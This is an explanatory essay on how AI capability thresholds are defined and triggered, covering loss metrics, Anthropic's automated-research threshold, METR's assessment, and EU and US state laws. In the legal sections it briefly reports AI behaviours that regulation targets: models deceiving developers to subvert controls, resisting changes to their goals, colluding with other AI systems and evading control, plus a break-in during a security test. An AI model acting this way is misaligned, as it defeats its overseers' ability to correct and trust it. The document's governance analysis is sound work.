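Loss works best as a measure within one laboratory, where researchers use the same test text and similar methods from one model to the next. Kaplan's article includes loss and capability scores for seven recent Anthropic models, from Fable 5 to an unreleased November 2026 model.

| Anthropic model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
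| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

In 20 of the 21 possible pairs, the model with the lower loss has the higher score. In the exception, the August model has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scores 1.6 points less. We would expect some of this agreement between any two things that improve over time, as with the schoolchildren's shoes and vocabulary. Still, a researcher at Anthropic who knew only a new model's loss could have guessed its rank fairly well. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes how the same regularity once helped regulators roughly predict what a larger training run would produce.

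The relationship between loss and capability isn't fixed, though. According to 机器之心, METR found that OpenAI's capability scores had not accelerated nearly as much as its loss had in 2026. Across the three Claude Sonnets, by contrast, scores improved with no change in loss. Forecasting capability from loss is reliable only while the later stages of training stay roughly the same, and developers change them constantly.

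Comparisons between laboratories are much harder. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains that each company uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of their loss curves are comparable. Fable 5.2's loss of 0.237 therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI, whose GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761.

Losses per token can't be compared directly when developers' software splits text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 100-character passage equally well, with a total loss of 30. If one developer's software splits the passage into 25 tokens and the other's splits it into 40, the first reports a loss of 1.2 per token and the second 0.75. Dividing by characters instead gives both models 0.3. Agreeing on which text to use is harder. A passage of computer code favours a developer that trains heavily on code, and any text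 the companies can see may end up in someone's training data. An independent body could keep a varied collection secret and run every company's models on it, but developers could still make their results look worse.

Developers could tie progress to safety without a common scale if each limited its own progress, for example by promising not to lower its loss by more than 5% before reaching a safety milestone. But this would keep the leading company ahead, so the companies behind it would have a good reason to refuse.

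Loss is therefore better suited to an alert threshold than to a binding limit. A developer could agree to run its full set of dangerous-capability tests whenever pretraining produced a base model with a loss well below any earlier one, before training it further or using it to do research. The developer would know the loss early and wouldn't have to decide whether the model was intelligent. But GPT-4.5 would have triggered this alert while o1 and o3 would not, so the developer would need a second alert for large gains after reinforcement learning.

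## Which thresholds give warning in time: automated AI research

Automated AI research is the best test of which thresholds give a verdict early enough to act on, because developers have worded its thresholds in several ways and Anthropic's models came close to more than one of the company's thresholds in 2026. Delay also matters unusually much here. If research were moving five times as fast as before, a company that took three months to reach a verdict would make fifteen months' worth of progress at the old pace in the meantime.

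### Anthropic's threshold from 2024 to 2026

Anthropic first set a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which includes both levels, a model reached the lower one if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". The company then had to strengthen its security and write a case explaining how it had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing the wrong goals.

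The higher level would be reached if Anthropic observed or projected two years' worth of progress in a single year, measured at the average pace of 2018 to 2024. Anthropic measured progress in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. It estimated that computing power had grown 4.2 times a year, that better algorithms multiplied effective compute by another 2.8, and that improvements after pretraining multiplied it by about 3. Together, these give growth of about 35 times a year. Two such years in one would mean a gain of 35², or 1,225 times, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

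Neither level was easy to assess, so Anthropic also set an easier checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. A model that fell short of the checkpoint was below both levels. This test was useful only while models were weak enough to fail it. By February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours at 50% reliability, so the checkpoint was unlikely to rule out either level for a model that capable.

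The remaining question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher. Anthropic decided that it could not, but conceded that this assessment was more subjective than it would have liked. When it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. Such a report serves much the same purpose as the written case that the threshold would have required. The promise clearly applied to Opus 4.6, because it is far easier to tell whether a new model is better than an old one than whether it could replace an employee.

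Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped the entry-level threshold, just as it was becoming difficult to stay below. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) had a single trigger for AI research, a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". The new version did require risk reports every three to six months, whether or not a model had crossed a threshold. But it no longer had an early marker, so a model could now take over all the work of junior researchers without triggering any of the policy's duties for automated research.

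METR (2026) reviewed the first of these risk reports in May and found that the section on AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research might speed up substantially before AI automated all of it.

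### Doubling progress without doubling productivity

Readers of version 3.0 pointed out that doubling the rate of progress could mean doubling the pace at which models improve or doubling how much each researcher gets done. In version 3.1, released in April, Anthropic explained that it meant the pace at which models improve, and said that this did not significantly change the policy. The difference was very large for anyone who had thought it meant how much each researcher gets done.

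Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) illustrates the point with invented round numbers. If computing power grows threefold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows ninefold. Each year's gain multiplies the last, so two years of such growth produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling the rate of progress therefore means gaining 81-fold in one year, rather than 18-fold.

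AI can't easily make a company's supply of chips grow faster. If computing power still grows only threefold, better algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27 (3 × 3 × 3), or three years of algorithmic progress in one. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, so tripling the pace of algorithmic progress takes more than tripling the researchers' output.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more labour is needed to speed up research. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in its investigation of Anthropic. Her simple economic model gives labour and experimental computing equal weight, so the pace of discovery is proportional to √(labour × computing). With the same chips, tripling the pace takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the inputs, Cotra puts the necessary increase at four to nine times,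 then raises it to about ten because researchers find the easy improvements first. Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models speed them up about twelvefold. It is encouraging that this is close to Cotra's figure, though she calls her estimate very uncertain.

In the same model, a company that doubled its researchers' output would discover better algorithms about 1.4 (√2) times as fast. With chip growth unchanged, its overall progress would be about 1.2 times as fast. The company would meet the threshold on the productivity reading but fall far short of it on Anthropic's.

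Version 3.4 makes the comparison stricter still. Progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly explain much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

The July revision settled whether to count AI research that only offsets a slowdown. For example, a chip shortage might have halved the rate of progress, but AI does enough of the research to keep the rate unchanged. AI has then doubled the pace compared with what would otherwise have happened, without any visible acceleration. Anthropic decided not to count this case because progress might well continue at a constant rate instead of running away. That is reasonable if runaway progress is the only concern,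 but people would also be overseeing much less of the research themselves, which is another reason for the logging and monitoring that the threshold brings.

The second test applies should Anthropic "observe or expect" the doubling, so a forecast is enough. The 2025 policy also allowed for forecasts, as it covered progress that the company "observed or projected". The ability to act on a forecast became important in the autumn of 2026.

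### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half people working full-time. METR accepted no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

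METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score described earlier. Since October 2025, scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

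These results are hard to judge against a threshold of exactly two. The July models, which METR thought might plausibly have crossed the threshold, were just as close to it. According to Zinner, METR calculated that Anthropic's own figures in the private version of its August risk report implied a factor of 1.97. Nobody can measure research progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

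The baseline is at least as hard to agree on. If a company's scores rose by 10 points a year until 2025, by 14 points during 2025 and by 20 points in 2026, the latest pace would be double the first rate but only 1.4 times the second. Under Anthropic's rule, the 2025 rate becomes the baseline if the company sustained it for long enough without significant help from AI, so someone has to decide how much AI contributed that year. Anthropic was fairly confident in August that its own speed-up in 2025 had other causes, although it thought AI had since helped sustain the faster pace. METR agrees that factors other than AI probably contributed at first.

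METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. One simple calculation splits the extra 0.9 in METR's estimate into 0.72 from AI and 0.18 from everything else. Without AI, Anthropic would then be progressing at 1.18 times its old pace, and its estimated pace of 1.9 times the old one is only about 1.6 times that. By this calculation, the company had not yet doubled the pace it would expect without AI. Cotra, using the same evidence, thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The policy doesn't specify how to work out what would have happened without AI, so it can't settle the disagreement.

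Epoch AI lists several ways to model the history of AI capabilities, including a steady rate, a break when reasoning models arrived, and various upward curves. The choice matters because a single jump might never happen again, whereas an upward curve implies that progress will keep getting faster. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a jump with Claude Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. Scores from unreleased models make that pattern hard to believe, so outsiders without those scores would have noticed the change late.

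The benchmarks also mainly measure tasks with clear answers. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is slow to confirm, as it is when choosing a new research direction. If research comes to depend on such choices, the benchmark trend could overstate how much real progress will speed up. However, Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding bears directly on the last part of Anthropic's test.

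Much of the evidence for this is secret. Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the material could speed up other developers. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledges that readers have to trust its judgment more than would be ideal. Still, an outside group did see the evidence, so the public isn't relying on Anthropic's word alone.

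### The November determination

While METR finished its work, Anthropic was preparing to go public and had to describe its risks to investors. Zinner traces how the company's account changed over fifteen days.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Position |
|---|---|---|
| October 26 | Anthropic's original prospectus | The company might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened |
| November 2 | First amendment | It had already missed one such acceleration, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
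| November 5 | METR's assessment | Progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before |
| November 9 | System card (safety document) for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| November 10 | Second amendment | Anthropic had met the threshold |

The last two entries, dated a day apart, do not contradict each other, because the system card covered one model and the second amendment covered where Anthropic's research was heading. The company said it based the determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

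From the same trend, a developer can truthfully report that no existing model has doubled the rate of progress and that it expects to exceed a doubling in the coming year. If progress over the past four quarters had been 1.6, 1.7, 1.9 and 2.0 times the old rate, the year's average would be 1.8, which is below the threshold. If the developer expected 2.1, 2.3, 2.5 and 2.7 over the next four, the coming year's average would be 2.4. If it waited to observe the 2.4, it would lose a year of preparation.

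Another reason to act on forecasts, according to the prospectus, is that much of the evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". Developers do the research first, then use it to train a model, and measure the model last. A benchmark score in November may reflect ideas from the previous spring that the researchers have since replaced with better ones.

But outsiders have very little information for judging the forecast. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when. METR saw some forecasts but could not publish them. It is also unclear which way the share sale would have biased the company. Announcing that research is accelerating might attract investors, but a company can also face legal trouble for omitting a known risk from its prospectus.

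### What Anthropic had to do next

Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop. Besides the security research, logging and outside review mentioned earlier, its policy lists systematic tests of its models' behaviour and better internal testing of its safeguards.

Anthropic had already begun some of this work, launching its ambitious security projects by April. In October it completed its goal for safeguard testing, nearly three months ahead of schedule. For this, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it built an automated system for finding ways past its biological-weapons filters and compared it with the people it had paid to look for them. Finding out late that safeguards are needed does less harm if the developer has already built them.

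But the duties are weaker than they would have been in 2025, so an early verdict is less useful. Under version 2.2, the main protection required after a projected doubling was security that could, at a minimum, stop a state from stealing the model. The current policy only recommends that standard for the industry as a whole. The company promises to research unprecedented security, but not to have it in place by any date.

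It is also unclear when one of the policy's safeguards applies. Anthropic guarantees a full external review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that "crosses the threshold for automated AI R&D". But a doubling of progress describes a series of models and the company that trains them, not a single model. After November 10, Anthropic had met the threshold while reporting that Mythos 5.2 had not, so readers could disagree about whether any existing model was highly capable and whether the guarantee had taken effect.

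The same phrase appears in Anthropic's promise to delay development when it is clearly in the lead. That promise covers models it "will imminently develop", so an expected crossing could trigger it, but only if Anthropic also has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. Anthropic wrote in the second amendment that it was still "evaluating the implications" of its determination. It could remove the ambiguity by naming the first model the duties apply to, or by applying them to the whole company from the date of the determination.

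### OpenAI's and Google's tests

OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement can also be reached in two ways. OpenAI's leading indicator is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". Its lagging indicator is a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. For example, a step like the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 would have to take only about four weeks.

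The first indicator is the closest any of these research thresholds comes to a cognitive criterion. It names a job, but it depends on how well the agent does that job, not on whether the agent could replace a particular staff at a particular cost. "Superhuman" is hard to judge because research requires many skills. An agent might write and run experiments faster than any person but be worse than a good graduate student at noticing that a project is hopeless. OpenAI doesn't specify whether an agent would have to beat the best scientist at everything or only produce better research overall.

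The second indicator is clearer about dates and numbers, although OpenAI would have to decide what counts as a generation. Google DeepMind's acceleration level 1 is simpler but vaguer. It covers a model whose use has already made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. Google placed Gemini 3 Pro below this level in November 2025. OpenAI's Critical finding for Astra concerned cybersecurity, not self-improvement.

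Applying each company's speed test to METR's central estimate of 1.9 shows how much the tests differ, though the comparison is rough because the companies use different baselines.

| Speed test | Pace required | Verdict at 1.9 times the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, acceleration level 1 | "Substantially" faster than historical rates | Probably crossed, if AI was responsible |
| Anthropic, observed | Twice the pace without AI | Just below, or further below with a stricter baseline |
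| Anthropic, expected | The same, but in a forecast | Crossed if the developer expects enough further acceleration |
| OpenAI, Critical (lagging indicator) | Five times the pace of 2024, for several months | Far below |

Google's test requires an increase to have already happened, but it could be the first of the four to be met because even a 40% increase might count as substantial. A low threshold can make up for a backward-looking test. OpenAI's lagging indicator is also backward-looking, but it has the highest threshold.

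Critics can therefore object that OpenAI's test would come too late to be much use. METR's complaint about Anthropic's February report, that research may accelerate a great deal before AI automates all of it, also applies here. If the speed of research doubled every year, going from twice the old pace to five times would take log₂(2.5), or about 1.3, years. During those 16 months, the company would make about 4.3 years' worth of progress at the old rate ((5 − 2) ÷ ln 2). It would then have to sustain the faster pace for several months before it met the test. If that meant three months, it could produce about three more generations of models in that time.

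OpenAI's best reply is that the Critical level is meant for halting development, and a company should not halt on weak evidence. A fivefold acceleration lasting several months could hardly be a statistical accident or the result of one good idea. The superhuman agent criterion is meant to give earlier warning, and the separate High level brings security controls sooner. OpenAI might also act before it is certain, as it did when it restricted work on its Astra model as soon as it couldn't rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity.

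The reply justifies a high threshold for a halt, but not the wide gap below it. A company's research could speed up from 1.2 times to four times its old pace while the company stayed at the High level, unless it decided that it had a superhuman research agent. The speed test would not require the company to slow down, bring in outside reviewers or keep better records as the pace rose. OpenAI could keep its fivefold test for halting and add a duty that takes effect when the pace doubles.

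### Acting on an early signal

Replacement tests gave the clearest results for Anthropic's models, but the current one would have given no warning. Anthropic reported on November 9 that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing its research staff, days after METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled.

The old entry-level test would probably have given better warning. In February 2026 Anthropic was already struggling to show that its best model fell below that threshold, nine months before the company determined that it had met the test for speed. The entry-level test was subjective, and a model can replace a junior researcher without doubling the pace of progress. But finding that the company could no longer rule out the entry-level threshold was a useful warning, and it didn't depend on a disputed baseline or a secret forecast.

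Forecasts can give the longest warning, but they will sometimes be wrong. A developer that expects progress to reach 2.4 times its old pace may find a year later that it stalled at 1.5 times. If the developer responded to the forecast by improving its security and logging, it spent some money but now has better security. If it stopped training for a year, it may have lost its lead to a less careful rival. Forecasts are therefore enough to justify duties that are cheap, reversible or slow to prepare. These include security against states, which is expensive, because a company that starts building it after the pace of progress has doubled will probably finish too late. A long halt should require firmer evidence than a forecast.

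Developers could also make their forecasts easier to trust. Anthropic could give METR a numerical forecast every quarter, stating the baseline, the expected pace and the share due to AI. METR could publish how accurate each forecast had been once the figures were a year old and less useful to competitors. If Anthropic had repeatedly forecast a pace of 1.5 times the baseline and the actual pace had been 2 times, readers would know to treat its next forecast of 1.8 as a reason to act.

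## What laws use as their trigger

Anthropic wrote its own threshold for automated research, gathered most of the evidence and decided in November that it had met the threshold. Legislators have to plan for a company that wants to show it hasn't met a threshold and can hire good lawyers to argue its case. A threshold in a law therefore has to satisfy some requirements that one in a company's own policy does not.

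Companies need to know in advance what the law covers, because it is unfair to punish them for crossing a threshold they could not have identified. The regulator has to prove its case, often from records that the company holds. The company must be able to appeal to a judge, who may know little about AI and will need facts to examine. The wording also has to be precise, because company lawyers will look for its most lenient meaning. Google can decide for itself whether its threshold for replacing "any team" of researchers means one team or every team, but if a fine depended on the answer, its lawyers would argue for every team.

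Governor Kathy Hochul raised the problem of fair notice when she signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. She objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026, before the act took effect, she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law.

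*California SB 53* (2025) puts similar demands into law. The state's technology department must review the main definitions every year, considering how early developers can tell whether the law covers them, how simple that is to determine, and whether others can verify it. The first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that earlier drafts would have let the attorney general make rules about the definitions.

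### How the EU turns generality into a number

The EU AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and heavier duties on those whose models pose a "systemic risk". *General-purpose AI models*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, quotes the Act's definition of a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". This is a minimal cognitive criterion. Under *Recital 97* of the Act, the definition should rest on functional characteristics and give companies legal certainty.

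A definition based on how many tasks a model can do leaves room for doubt, because tasks can be counted in different ways. Translating, summarising and rewriting documents could count as three tasks or as one, editing text. European lawmakers therefore added a numerical threshold. According to Taylor Wessing's *EU AI Act*, the Act treats a model as general-purpose if it has at least a billion parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) and was trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision.

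The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines add detail to the definition, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). They set an indicative threshold of 10²³ training operations for models that can generate language, images or video. A model above the threshold that only transcribes speech still falls outside the definition because its work is too narrow. The threshold therefore decides most cases, with "significant generality" used for the exceptions.

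The EU AI Act's heavier duties depend on "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, including its benchmark results, autonomy and number of business users in the EU. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model may pose a systemic risk because it is very capable or because it has a significant impact on the EU's internal market for other reasons.

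When a law's trigger is a comparison with the most advanced models, a model's status changes as newer ones are released. A model that matched the best of 2025 will be well behind by 2027, although it will be just as useful to an attacker. The threshold of 10²⁵ operations avoids this problem because it stays fixed until the Commission changes it.

A provider whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It has to support the argument with evidence, and the Commission can reject it. This is a sensible way to divide the burden of proof, because the Commission has to establish only one number and the provider, which has far better access to the model, has to make the harder argument about what the model can do.

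### What California and New York define

California and New York define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most duties apply to developers of these models that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. New York's amended law, *S. 8828*, copies most of California's definitions and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

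Both states define a "catastrophic risk" by its effects. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon, acted harmfully without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control.

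The baseline is better than those some companies use. A developer may disregard information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, so it can't excuse its model's advice on weapons by showing that a rival's chatbot gives similar advice.

One clause raises the question of a model's intent again. It covers cyberattacks and anything a model does without oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. For people, these crimes generally require a particular state of mind. By referring to an imagined human, the lawmakers avoid deciding whether models have intentions, but a court would still have to decide what that human intended. If a model moved $2 billion into the wrong account, for example, the court would have to decide whether a person making the same transfer would have been stealing or would have misread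 a number.

| Clause | Where it applies | Kind of wording |
|---|---|---|
| Significant generality and a wide range of distinct tasks | EU, all general-purpose models | Cognitive, judged by work |
| Capabilities that match or exceed the most advanced models | EU, systemic risk | Cognitive, relative to other models |
| More than 10²⁵ training operations | EU, presumption of high-impact capabilities | Input |
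| Significant impact on the internal market | EU, systemic risk | Effect |
| More than 10²⁶ training operations | California and New York, frontier models | Input |
| Expert-level help with a weapon | California and New York, catastrophic risk | Effect, with an expert as the yardstick |
| Conduct that would be a serious crime if a human had done it | California and New York, catastrophic risk | Effect, with a possible mental element |
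| Deceiving the developer to subvert its controls | California and New York, incident reports | Cognitive, judged by behaviour |

No clause in the table depends on whether AI can replace a worker at a given cost. To write such a clause, a legislator would have to choose whose workers and whose wages to use, and the answer would differ from company to company.

### Companies write the second threshold

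The number of operations and the developer's revenue determine who has to comply, but not which abilities are dangerous. California leaves that to each large developer, which must publish a framework describing how it defines and assesses its own capability thresholds. New York requires the same description "in detail".

California's legislators considered defining the capabilities themselves, but an amendment listed in a State Assembly analysis folded the definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of "catastrophic risk". The law therefore specifies the harm and leaves each company to work out which capabilities could cause it. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the reasoning behind this approach. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their safety practices and disclose their evidence, and government bodies check their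 claims.

The EU does something similar through its Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code lists capabilities for signatories to consider, such as long-term planning, automating AI research and recognising an evaluation. A separate list covers propensities, such as making things up, resisting changes to the model's goals and colluding with other AI systems. These lists include both tasks and mental abilities, but companies use them to look for risks, and neither list sets a level at which safeguards are required.

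Signatories must set their own risk tiers. The Code, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, requires them to base the tiers on capabilities and allows them to add propensities or risk estimates. The tiers must be "measurable", and each risk must have at least one tier that the model has not reached.

That last requirement is useful because it prevents a company from running out of thresholds and treating every later model as being at the same level. For example, Astra has already reached OpenAI's highest level for cybersecurity. If OpenAI used only its High and Critical levels to meet the Code, it would now have to define another level above them.

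California and New York have neither requirement, so they leave the wording to companies. They also punish companies for breaking their own frameworks, which gives companies a reason to choose vague wording. The attorney general can check whether a developer kept a promise to improve security once AI does half of its research hours, but it would be almost impossible to show that a developer broke a promise of "appropriate" security once capabilities become "significant." Both states also exempt statements about risk that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, and more statements count as reasonable when the threshold is vague.

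The penalties are small as well. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large. New York's is the same for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The fine alone would not deter a developer that could avoid $50 million of security work by interpreting its own threshold in its favor, though the developer might worry about its reputation.

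A company can also change its threshold. California law requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days but sets no standard for the justification, so a single line, like the one Anthropic gave for narrowing its threshold for novel biological weapons, might be enough.

A company may leave some promises out of the document it writes to comply with the law. OpenAI (2026) wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to cover its duties in California and Europe, but its Preparedness Framework also includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. A regulator would probably find it harder to enforce a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework.

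The best defence of this arrangement is that legislators would write worse thresholds and take longer to correct them. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times in three years, sometimes because a threshold turned out to be unworkable. But a law could leave the wording to companies and still require it to be specific. California may be moving in that direction. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). A November announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), set out the next steps toward mandatory standards.

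### Whether counting operations catches the right models

Because companies write the second threshold, it matters a great deal whether the first one covers the right models. In December, Kaplan gave reason to doubt that it does when he said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He was repeating what Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, had said the same day.

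The figure can be compared with the laws' limit only if Anthropic counted operations as the laws do. California and New York count the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. A model that used 7 × 10²⁵ operations in pretraining and 3.5 × 10²⁵ in reinforcement learning would therefore be a frontier model, at 1.05 × 10²⁶, although neither stage reaches the limit alone. If Anthropic had counted only pretraining, many of its models might have been over the limit after all. But backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, reports that McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so the comparison seems fair.

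The EU also counts the computing used to generate synthetic training data. Suppose training a small model takes 0.8 × 10²⁵ operations, and a larger model uses another 0.5 × 10²⁵ to write the small model's training text. The EU's total is 1.3 × 10²⁵, which is over the European limit. California's definition doesn't mention synthetic data, so its total would probably be 0.8 × 10²⁵.

So most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall outside the states' definition of a frontier model. Anthropic may still be covered as a company, because one model above the limit is enough to make it a frontier developer. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that "most" leaves room for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have exceeded the limit. But the duties to publish a report on each new model and to report serious incidents apply only to models above the limit. For the others, California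 merely encourages developers to report incidents.

According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish said that relying on the limit of 10²⁶ operations alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. But a lower limit might not have brought it within them. California's reporting duty covers four kinds of incident, and three of them require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth requires that a model deceive its developer to subvert its controls, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI could have argued that a break-in during a cybersecurity test met none of these definitions.

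The European limit works much better. A model trained with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations can still exceed 10²⁵, and the Commission can designate a capable model that is below both. Anthropic has recommended since June that regulators lower the limit for large developers to 10²⁵. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. Anthropic deserves some credit for recommending a rule likely to cover more of its own models, though the duties are not heavy.

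The lower limit would also go out of date. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that better algorithms were producing a 2.8-fold gain each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today could be reproduced with 10²⁵ in about 2.2 years (ln 10 ÷ ln 2.8), and sooner if AI is speeding up the research. Lowering the limit about every two years would be reasonable. Including too many models does little harm, because a developer with less than $500 million in revenue has to publish only basic facts about each model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses.

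The disclosure weakens a common argument for counting operations, that outsiders can check the count. Outsiders had been estimating Anthropic's training runs for years, and McCandlish says they generally guessed too high. A regulator would need the company's records to do better. With those records, counting operations is still far easier than judging intelligence, and a developer can calculate the total before it starts training. Operations are therefore a good trigger for duties to test and report, but not for expensive safeguards, because the count doesn't measure what the model can do.

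### Federal proposals and a new name for AI

In early December, Congress was considering three proposals that go further than the state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in Transformer, describes the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

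To use these powers, the regulator would need tests for which models are advanced, which are dangerous, and how much capability has grown. Counting operations could identify advanced models, at least roughly, but not dangerous ones, and it would be a bad measure of growth if most of the improvement came from better algorithms. The SAFE AI Act's limits would therefore need a measure like the ones Pachocki and Kaplan disagree about.

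Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants federal law to include a speed limit, which is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems keep building better AI systems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists it among five elements that Amodei considers a minimum, along with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and measures to pace the frontier. The speed limit would be an effect-based trigger, so Congress would face the same disputes over baselines and chips as Anthropic. Amodei does not want a federal law to stop states from going further in most areas, which would let them try different wordings.

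A White House executive order of September 29, 2026 told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". *What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the order did not change AI's legal definition. The phrase sounds like a very demanding cognitive criterion, but in federal documents it now covers AI as simple as a spam filter, which makes it harder to use as a legal threshold. If Congress wants a threshold for systems that outperform people at nearly everything, it will have to define them some other way.

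### A dispute in court

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to adopt much stronger security once its models reach a threshold for automated research. An employee then tells California's attorney general that the models have reached it and that the developer has done nothing. The attorney general sues the developer for breaking its framework and, as in most civil cases, has to show that the claim is more likely true than false. The evidence each side can bring depends on how the developer worded the threshold.

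If the threshold is 10²⁶ operations, the case depends mostly on records. According to the logs, 20,000 chips ran for 150 days, and each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second. The company crossed the threshold if the chips averaged 40% of that speed, for a total of 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations, but not if they averaged 38%, for a total of 0.98 × 10²⁶. An engineer with access to the logs could settle a dispute over which percentage is right.

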